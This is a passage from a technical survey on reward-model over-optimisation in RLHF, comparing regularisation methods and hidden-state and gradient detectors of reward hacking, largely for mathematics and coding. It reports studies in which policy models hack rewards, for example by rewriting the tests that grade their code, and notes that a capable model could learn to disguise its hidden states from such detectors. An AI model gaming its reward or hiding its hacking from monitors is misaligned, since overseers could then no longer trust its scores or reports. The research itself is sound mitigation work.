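The same experiment gives the most direct evidence that BSR changes the representation. Hong and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the hidden states, which measures roughly how many directions they make use of. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states and $p_j=\sigma_j/\sum_i\sigma_i$, the effective rank is

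$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big).$$

Effective rank equals $k$ when the states spread evenly over $k$ directions. The model trained with the ordinary loss had an effective rank of 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 33.5 and 33.6 for the model trained with BSR. Hong and colleagues interpret the first model's increase as a sign of overfitting. On the unfamiliar RM-Bench data, however, the two models have almost the same effective rank, so BSR changed how the model represents its training data without making its representation of new responses richer.

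### Training policies with the penalty

Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five epochs against each of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The proxy reward kept rising for both policies. The gold score also kept rising with BSR, but it stalled in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model. That stall is over-optimisation in the usual sense, and the BSR penalty delayed it for at least the length of this run.

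They then trained a policy against the two 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares responses to general prompts with those of a reference model. The win rate is corrected for length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Reward model with BSR | 1,337 | 9.02% |

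The abstract by Hong and colleagues summarises this as 40% shorter responses and a 7% higher win rate, but the two figures have different baselines. The BSR policy's responses are 40% shorter than those of the untrained policy, while its win rate is 7% higher than that of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The 7% is a relative increase, from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a difference that small could easily be noise, though the reduction in length is too large to be.

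BSR also changed the scale of the rewards. During training, they ranged from about −11 to −5 with the ordinary model and from −1 to 1 with BSR. The KL coefficient was the same, so the KL penalty was about three times as strong relative to the rewards with BSR. This can't explain the shorter responses, because a stronger KL penalty would have kept the length closer to the original 2,247, but it could explain some of the stability of training.

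### Pairs that differ in one step

Limiting the distance between hidden states could be counterproductive in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single number. Xie and colleagues show that a reward model trained with the ranking loss already learns least from such pairs. The head's gradient depends on the distance between the two states as well as on the error. If a reward model misranks two pairs by one point each, and the states are 2 apart in one pair and 20 apart in the other, the head's gradients have lengths of 1.5 and 14.6. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradient of the whole model. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients.

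Their method, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Close pairs then count for more and distant pairs for less. In one example that the ordinary model ranked wrongly and NormBT ranked correctly, two programs for finding the largest prime factor of $n$ differ in a single letter, because the wrong one tests whether $n$ is prime instead of the factor $j$.

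Xie and colleagues also compared NormBT with BSR on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning items was 75.4% with the ordinary loss, 74.4% with BSR and 80.7% with NormBT. BSR left the overall average almost unchanged, so its benefits didn't carry over to this model and benchmark.

NormBT improved accuracy less in mathematics alone than in reasoning overall. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 54.0% to 55.8% on RM-Bench, from 43.7% to 44.5% on PPE, and from 40.4% to 43.2% on RewardBench 2, a difference of five problems. In best-of-$n$ on general prompts, with $n$ up to 402, NormBT selected responses with higher gold scores than the ordinary loss did. Xie and colleagues didn't test it in reinforcement learning.

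### How reward training can distort a representation

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured the effect of further reward training on a narrow dataset. They started with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which reliably scored sound advice above harmful advice, and trained it on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was labelled as chosen.

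At the last token, from which the head computes the score, the angle between the hidden states of sound and harmful responses shrank from about 28° to 4°, while the head itself barely changed. The average margin between their scores fell from 37 points to 3, and the model now scored the harmful response higher in 9.5% of pairs. When Puri and Prakash averaged the hidden states over the whole response, the angle shrank by at most 8.5°. Most of the distinction was therefore still present elsewhere in the response, but much less of it reached the last token.

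In two other runs, they trained the model to prefer harmful medical or financial advice. The angle shrank by a similar amount, and accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 fell from 78.1% to 75.4% and 72.1%, although neither dataset involved mathematics. Narrow reward training can thus damage unrelated skills. However, a model can still rank responses well when the angle is small. The model trained on politeness ranked more than 90% of the advice pairs correctly.

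### Keeping the language-model head

The earlier paper *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses distortion at the start of training. Developers usually replace the part of the language model that predicts the next token with a reward head that has random weights. For a linear head with weights $w$, the ranking loss pushes the chosen response's hidden state along $w$ and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Because $w$ is random at first, the early updates disturb useful features by moving hidden states in directions unrelated to response quality.

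Freezing the language model would prevent the damage, but it makes the reward model less accurate. A frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a trainable head reached 63.8% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 72.1% when the whole model was trainable. The aim is therefore to let the features change, but no more than necessary.

The generalizable reward model (GRM) therefore keeps both heads on the same hidden states. The reward head learns to rank, the language-model head learns to generate text, and the total loss is

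$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}} .$$

Yang, Ding and colleagues tried three text losses. Here $\pi$ is the model's own probability for a response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that of the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant:

- The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$, makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.
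- DPO without a reference, $-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$, saves the memory needed for the original model.
- The imitation loss, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)$, only makes the chosen response more likely.

The GRM paper derives these losses from a hypothetical setup in which the reward model trains against an adversarial policy that maximises its scores under a KL penalty. The best such policy has the exponential form given earlier, so the adversary drops out of the equations and leaves a DPO term and an imitation term. The reward determines the policy in that derivation, but GRM's two heads have separate weights, so the derivation motivates the method without guaranteeing that it is robust to an adversary.

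### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Yang, Ding and colleagues trained the Gemma model on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of general preference data. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same source and on two unfamiliar sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench's human judgements of chatbot answers.

| Method | Held-out, 40,000 pairs | HHH, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | Held-out, 400,000 pairs | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
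|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, imitation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With the larger dataset, the imitation loss improved accuracy by only 1 point on held-out pairs but by 6 points on HHH-Alignment. This is expected if the method preserves general features, but the evidence is indirect because accuracy doesn't measure how far the hidden states moved from the original model's. The model also learned from an additional task, which could have improved accuracy by itself.

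The results closest to mathematics are on RewardBench's reasoning items. All the GRM figures here are for models trained with the imitation loss. Label smoothing is a simple alternative that treats each preference label as slightly uncertain.

| Starting model | Training pairs | Ordinary | Label smoothing | GRM, linear head | GRM, nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.8 | 60.2 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
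| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 57.9 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 71.2 |

GRM with a linear head outperforms a reward model trained with the ordinary loss in every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRM reached 92.3%, compared with 86.4% for a published model trained from the same starting point on the same data.

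However, these figures are unstable. Ten times more data lowered the linear GRM's accuracy by 8 points with Gemma and raised label smoothing's by 17. After an extensive search for a good learning rate, Xie and colleagues got 75.4% from the ordinary loss with the same Gemma model and 80,000 pairs from the same collection, more than either Gemma GRM achieved with 400,000 pairs. RewardBench's mathematics items are also the ones that a reward model can pass by detecting style.

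A later test suggests that GRMs still rely heavily on style. *HARVE* compares several reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter GRM preferred the correct solution only 36.2% of the time, well below chance, while a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did so 69.7% of the time. The two models differ in much besides the text loss, so the comparison doesn't show that the loss reduced accuracy, but the loss clearly wasn't enough to make the GRM's scores track correctness.

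### Best-of-n and PPO against a gold reward model

The evidence that GRM reduces over-optimisation is stronger, but all of it comes from dialogue. Yang, Ding and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 pairs, trained proxies on them, and ran best-of-$n$ on 1,000 new prompts with $n$ up to 405. With some of the ordinary methods, the gold score levelled off or fell beyond about 150 samples (a divergence of 4) while the proxy score kept rising, whereas both scores kept rising with GRM. Among the 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM raised the gold score by about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary proxy.

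The weaker proxy reward models failed sooner under PPO. When Yang, Ding and colleagues trained the Gemma policy for one epoch, its gold score began to fall early with the ordinary methods while the proxy score rose. With GRM, both scores rose together. When they reversed a random 25% of the training labels, over-optimisation became more severe for most methods, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

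Unlike the five-episode test of contrastive training, this experiment applied enough optimisation for the ordinary reward models to fail, so it can show a difference in robustness. It doesn't show whether GRM resists exploitation more than its higher accuracy would predict, because the proxies didn't have equal held-out loss. The gold model may also have favoured GRM in the 7-billion-parameter comparison, since the gold model and the larger proxies came from the same Mistral model. A method that preserves Mistral's original features could bring a proxy closer to the gold model just because of this shared origin, although this can't explain the gains with Gemma proxies.

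*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also constrains the features, by computing the reward from a sparse set of non-negative factors so that only a few contribute to any one score. It estimates uncertainty to avoid overconfident peaks. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 with the ordinary loss to 0.123. The proxy also stayed closer to the gold reward as best-of-$n$ moved further from the starting policy. An information bottleneck, which limits how much information the hidden state can carry, has a similar purpose.

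*BaseReward* (2025), which trains reward models for text and images, tried restricting scores with a penalty similar to BSR, at weights up to 0.1, but left it out of the final recipe.

### What might carry over to mathematics

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model for mathematical solutions with BSR or a text-generation loss, then tracked checked accuracy while a policy trained against it. *Right Makes Might* is the closest work, but it constrains the policy's hidden states rather than the reward model's, so it can't show whether similar constraints would make a reward model harder to exploit.

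BSR might help less in mathematics than in dialogue, because training on mathematics often uses GRPO, which already limits the effect of extreme scores. RLOO's advantages grow in proportion to the differences between scores, so one extreme score can dominate an update. In GRPO, no advantage in a group of $G$ solutions can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 for 16 solutions. GRPO's advantages also don't depend on the overall scale of the scores, so BSR could help only by changing the order of the solutions or the relative gaps between their scores.

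The penalty could be more useful for comparing scores between problems, which the ranking loss alone doesn't allow. For a given margin, the average of squared scores is smallest when the chosen solution scores as far above zero as the rejected one scores below it. If a model learned this for every problem, the sign of a score would suggest whether a solution is correct. A developer could then discard solutions with negative scores. Best-of-$n$ would not benefit, because it compares only solutions to the same problem.

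A text-generation loss has a different weakness in mathematics, where a flawed solution may share almost all of its text with a correct one. The imitation version trains the model only on correct solutions. Learning to write the correct step could help the model notice the flaw, but the loss doesn't require the hidden states of the two solutions to differ. Only the ranking loss requires this, and its updates are weakest for these pairs. Combining GRM with the reweighting in NormBT would address both problems, and Xie and colleagues list the interaction between their method and such added losses as future work.

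## Using internal features to detect and correct exploitation

The methods above shape a reward model's hidden states during its training and use only its score afterwards. Other methods keep reading the hidden states while a search or training run uses the reward model, and lower the reward when those states look suspicious. Most of these methods assume that responses exploiting the reward model look unusual. This assumption has held fairly well in dialogue, where exploitation is often obvious repetition or evasion. There is less evidence for it in mathematics, where exploitative responses can look ordinary and legitimate ones can look unusual.

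### An information bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend InfoRM, a reward model that they introduced in 2024. InfoRM compresses the hidden state into a much shorter vector $S$ and computes the score from that. If $X$ is the text and $Y$ records which of two responses people preferred, training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y).$$

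The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ measures how much information $S$ contains about the preference. The conditional term $I(X;S\mid Y)$ measures how much additional information $S$ contains about the text once the preference is known. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the penalty on that additional information.

Neither quantity is practical to compute, so training maximises a lower bound. For each of 128 or 256 dimensions, an encoder outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $v$, and draws a random value from that normal distribution. A small network $g$ turns the resulting vector $s$ into a score. For a chosen and a rejected response, the objective is

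$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big)-\beta\,(K_c+K_r),\qquad K=\sum_{\text{dimensions}}\tfrac12\big(m^2+v^2-1-\ln v^2\big).$$

The first term is the usual ranking objective. $K$ is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal. A dimension that doesn't depend on the text has $m=0$ and $v=1$, so its divergence is zero. A dimension that separates chosen from rejected responses with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.82 per response. At $\beta=0.1$, the value that worked best, the penalty is 0.16 per pair, so training keeps the dimension only if it improves the ranking term by more than that.

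The bottleneck removes information that doesn't predict preference in the training data, so it can keep misleading information that does. If annotators tend to prefer long responses, for example, it can keep information about length. However, policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained against an ordinary reward model, perhaps because length predicted preference too weakly to outweigh the bottleneck's penalty for retaining it.

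### Mahalanobis distance

Miao and colleagues found that exploitative responses lie far from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space. They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the starting policy's vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

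Suppose there are two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The squared distance of a response at $(a,b)$ is then $(a^2+b^2-1.6ab)/0.36$:

| Features | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of ordinary responses at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.05 | 57% |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 | 11% |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 6.32 | 0.0000002% |

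The last two responses are equally far from the mean in a straight line. But the features normally rise together, so a response that is high on one and low on the other is far more unusual. Mahalanobis distance separated exploitative responses from ordinary ones in InfoRM's space, but straight-line distance and cosine similarity did not.

The last column assumes that the features are normally distributed, so the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. The detection statistic, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, relies on the same assumption. It is the share of the trained policy's responses that lie farther out than 99% of ordinary responses should. An unchanged policy would score about 1%. During training against an ordinary reward model, the statistic stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping the run at that point gave a better policy than adding a KL penalty did.

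The same distance can also serve as a penalty during training, with the policy maximising

$$r(x,y)-\gamma D(s).$$

Miao and colleagues justify this as a form of pessimism. Suppose the score is a linear function $\theta^\top h$ of features $h$, and the true weights lie somewhere near the estimate $\hat\theta$, within $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)\le B$. The lowest score consistent with that uncertainty is

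$$\hat\theta^\top h-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}.$$

The subtracted term is a Mahalanobis distance measured from zero, and the paper then measures it from the mean instead. The paper calls the penalty theoretically equivalent to pessimism, but InfoRM's scoring network is not linear, so the derivation supports the penalty only by analogy.

In high dimensions, the penalty also has the side effect of favouring responses closer to the mean than almost any the starting policy writes. With 128 features, an ordinary response lies about $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$ from the mean. At $\gamma=0.1$, the value that worked best, the penalty lowers its reward by about 1.1 points, while a response exactly at the mean loses nothing.

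### Results in dialogue

Miao and colleagues trained reward models on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained policies against them with PPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the method named first won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

| Comparison | Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
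|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM vs ordinary | Helpful | 58.5–13.9 | 75.5–8.6 | 71.1–13.4 | 40.5–20.1 |
| InfoRM vs ordinary | Harmless | 63.6–7.6 | 68.6–9.5 | 69.7–5.9 | 69.2–6.5 |
| InfoRM vs ordinary with KL penalty | Helpful | 64.4–9.9 | 70.5–9.1 | 62.1–14.7 | 63.1–12.1 |
| InfoRM vs ordinary with KL penalty | Harmless | 34.9–28.4 | 37.6–32.9 | 29.7–37.8 | 25.1–27.3 |
| InfoRM with distance penalty vs InfoRM with KL penalty | Helpful | 57.0–13.0 | 50.7–15.9 | 51.2–17.0 | 62.4–16.8 |
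| InfoRM with distance penalty vs InfoRM with KL penalty | Harmless | 30.0–24.2 | 33.3–27.2 | 31.6–27.5 | 32.0–26.0 |

InfoRM easily beat an ordinary reward model when neither had a penalty. But on harmlessness prompts, an ordinary reward model with a well-tuned KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM alone. The distance penalty's advantage over a KL penalty was also much smaller on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts.

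For Mistral and Qwen, InfoRM was 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on held-out pairs. Yet policies trained against the ordinary model deteriorated late in training, while those trained against InfoRM held up on helpfulness prompts and declined only somewhat on harmlessness prompts. This is further evidence against Gao, Schulman and Hilton's guess that equal held-out loss means equal robustness. But InfoRM was also 1 to 2 points more accurate on RewardBench with these two models, so its advantage may come only from scoring unfamiliar responses more accurately.

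The evidence that exploitative responses appear as outliers comes from four language models and 15 datasets, none of them a mathematics benchmark. GPT-4 judged which responses were exploitative, using instructions that listed severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. A fluent solution with one wrong calculation would not have counted. Policies trained with the distance penalty also produced few outliers, but this is weak evidence of less exploitation because the penalty targets the same distance used to define outliers.

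Outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states did not reliably mark exploitative responses. Miao and colleagues therefore restrict the penalty and the statistic to InfoRM's compressed space.

### Penalising unfamiliar solutions in mathematics

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a related idea on mathematics, using an ordinary reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on the policy's own solutions to GSM8K training problems. The network's error should be higher on unfamiliar solutions, so they subtracted the squared error from the reward model's score when choosing the best of $n$ solutions.

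The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model an older one from the OpenAssistant project. The table shows accuracy at the best $n$ and at $n=512$:

| Solutions chosen by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, $n=512$ | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 |

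The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. This depended on the reward model's features, since predicting a random network's outputs instead never gave more than 74.9% at $n=512$. Larger predictors matched the hidden states more closely but were slightly worse detectors, presumably because they also predicted unfamiliar solutions well.

On MATH-500, familiarity alone did better than familiarity combined with the reward model's score. Choosing the most familiar solution resembles a majority vote, and it can beat a poor reward model without assessing whether the reasoning is sound.

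Formatting may explain much of the gain. The prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution without this marker first out of 1,000, and a short, correct solution with the marker 976th. The penalty almost exactly reversed their ranks. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that the missing marker made the wrong solution look unfamiliar. If the answer checker also relied on the marker, a preference for familiar formatting would raise accuracy by itself. That could also explain why this policy's accuracy on MATH-500 was so low.

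### Causal reward adjustment

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) look for particular features that mislead a process reward model, then cancel those features' effect on its scores without retraining it. They don't penalise unusual solutions in general. In one of their examples, the reward model gives a score of 0.973 to a step that restricts $x$ to $5\le x\le -5$, which no number satisfies.

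To find such features, they train a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the reward model. The autoencoder rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a longer list $z$ of features, most of them zero, and reconstructs the hidden state from it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_e^\top z .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list of features is eight times as long as the hidden state. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. The training data were 18,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, which contain over 190,000 steps in total.

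Song and colleagues then split steps into those that are wrong but score highly and all the rest. For each feature, they compare its average value in the two groups using

$$t=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1+\sigma_0^2/n_0}},$$

and select features with $|t|>4$. Here $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $n$ are the mean, variance and number of steps in each group.

This test can select the wrong features. The comparison group includes low-scoring steps, so a feature that legitimately raises scores may be more active among the wrong, high-scoring steps. Comparing those steps only with correct steps that score equally highly would be more informative. Features can also pass the threshold by chance: one of the reward models has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state and therefore nearly 33,000 features per layer, of which about two would pass this way.

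The adjustment asks what the reward model would have scored a step if the selected feature had taken other values. It substitutes each value $z$ in turn, reconstructs the hidden state, computes the score, and averages the scores according to how common each value is:

$$R_{\text{adjusted}}(x)=\sum_z R(x,z)\,P(z).$$

In this invented example, a flawed step has a feature value of 2 and a sound one has a value of 0:

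| Feature value | Share of all steps | Score of flawed step | Score of sound step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.75 (original) |
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.95 (original) | 0.95 |
| Weighted average | | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The flawed step originally scores higher, but the adjustment reverses the order. Statisticians call this a backdoor adjustment. It works if the feature is unrelated to correctness. If the feature also carries evidence that a step is sound, averaging over its values removes that evidence too.

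Song and colleagues tested the adjustment in beam search, keeping four partial solutions at a time. Each cell shows accuracy before and after:

| Policy | Math-Shepherd reward model, MATH | Math-Shepherd, GSM8K | Qwen reward model, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |
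| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. The gains were larger with the older Math-Shepherd reward model than with the newer Qwen one. With the two smaller policies, however, switching to the Qwen model raised accuracy more than adjusting Math-Shepherd did, except for Llama on GSM8K.

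The adjustment lowered the scores of wrong, high-scoring steps by only about 0.04 on average. A step that scored 0.973 would typically still score above 0.9, so the gains probably come from cases where the candidates had similar scores. Changing randomly chosen features barely affected the scores, which suggests that the selected features matter. But the experiments used a single search width, so they don't show whether the adjustment helps more in wider searches, as it should if it reduces over-optimisation. A policy trained against the adjusted scores might also learn to exploit other features.

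### Reading the policy instead of the reward model

The reward model's hidden states encode how it represents a solution, while the policy's hidden states reflect the computation that produced the solution and may reveal a shortcut that leaves no trace in the text. Two 2026 studies of coding look for directions in the policy's hidden states that are linked to reward hacking. In coding, this usually means tampering with tests or writing code that does no more than pass them.

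Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let small models rewrite the tests that graded their programs. They found a "shortcut" direction by averaging the difference in hidden states between paired sentences, such as one about closing support tickets without fixing the problem and one about fixing it. Although none of the sentences was about coding, the direction separated hacked from legitimate programs with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored close to chance.

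They then reduced the reward of programs that scored above average on this direction. With Phi-4-mini, the share of hacked programs fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Accuracy on coding problems, measured without access to the tests, rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. A model that never had the chance to hack scored 15.2%.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, intervene only when the model is in use. They contrasted passages in which Qwen3.5-27B decided to hack with passages in which it declined to, and obtained a direction $v$ of length 1. Whenever a hidden state $h$ reaches beyond a threshold $\tau$ along that direction, they remove the excess:

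$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\ v^\top h-\tau)\,v .$$

On programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, this cut hacking from 27% to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on ordinary tasks. Written instructions against hacking did about as well, at 2%. The directions also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language, but the thresholds needed resetting.

Meek and colleagues avoid training against such a direction because a capable model can learn to disguise its hidden states. Wu and Tang instead make the direction part of the reward, which creates an incentive for the policy to find shortcuts the direction doesn't detect.

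In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used gradients instead of hidden states to detect reward hacking, including in mathematics. They hid the correct answer in each problem's ID number and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using an answer check as the reward. For each solution, they computed how the policy's parameters would have to change to make that solution more likely. They compressed these gradients, sorted them into two clusters, and inspected 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contained the hacking. Clustering hidden states from the same layers usually worked less well.

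After full training on the leaky problems, accuracy without the leaked answer was 5.7%, compared with 48.4% after training on clean problems. When Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped early and fine-tuned on solutions that the detector classified as honest, accuracy reached 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for fine-tuning on randomly selected correct answers.

Neither the policy's representations nor the reward model's can replace the other. The policy may make an ordinary mistake that the reward model overrates. Best-of-$n$ will select that solution, but a detector reading the policy's states has no shortcut to find. Conversely, when a sound solution and a flawed one have the same hidden state in the reward model, the policy's states might still differ.

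### When exploitation looks ordinary

A flawed mathematical solution can look almost identical to a correct one. In the cookie problem, solution B differs from A only in a wrong conversion and the numbers that follow from it. If its features lie at (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example, 57% of ordinary responses are at least as unusual, so no reasonable threshold would catch it. Xie and colleagues found that, of all the categories in RewardBench, reasoning had the pairs with the closest hidden states. Compression might make this worse, since a bottleneck is unlikely to preserve a single digit unless digits often determine which solution is preferred.

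*Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) found a similar weakness in general-purpose text embeddings. How well they distinguished familiar problems from unfamiliar ones varied greatly between pairs of datasets, and using full solution steps instead of answers didn't help. According to the paper, embeddings of meaning don't accurately reflect a problem's difficulty or the digits in it.

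Even a good detector may only delay over-optimisation until best-of-n sampling draws more solutions. In the earlier worked example, 0.1% of solutions share a flawed pattern and outscore all the others. Suppose a detector removes 90% of these flawed solutions and no correct ones. Best-of-1,000 is then right 90% of the time instead of 37%, but best-of-10,000 is right only 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning could be worse, because it can make the undetected flawed solutions more common.

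Exploitation also stops being unusual once a policy has learned it. Wang, Pham and colleagues found that their detector got worse when hacking exceeded 90% of solutions, because the clustering method favours groups of similar size. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing responses with the starting policy's, but genuine improvement can also make responses differ from those.

### When correct work looks unusual

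A correct solution can look strange because its method is new. In the cookie problem, a policy could first divide each batch among the 16 people, giving 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 cookies per person per batch, and then multiply by four. If the starting policy almost never solves problems this way, a distance penalty lowers the reward for this correct solution, and beam search could discard it after the first step.

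The problem is worst on hard questions. If only 1% of a policy's solutions are correct, and they depend on an idea that the other 99% miss, the correct solutions are the outliers. A penalty on unfamiliarity favours the common mistake, as a majority vote would. Yu, Wu and Block criticise limits on the policy's whole output distribution for blocking better responses that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty applies to each response separately, but it also measures only familiarity, and they trained the predictor on all the policy's solutions, correct or not. Training the predictor only on correct solutions might help, but the penalty would still fall on methods missing from that set.

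Penalising unusual solutions assumes that wrong solutions tend to be more unusual than correct ones. This is easy to test in mathematics, where answers can be checked. A researcher could take the solutions that a reward model scores highest, check their answers, and calculate how often a randomly chosen wrong solution is more unusual than a randomly chosen correct one. If the result were near 50%, the penalty would add only noise, and if it were below 50%, the penalty would favour wrong solutions. The test would need to separate easy problems from hard ones, because the penalty could work well on average but still hinder the policy on problems it has yet to learn.
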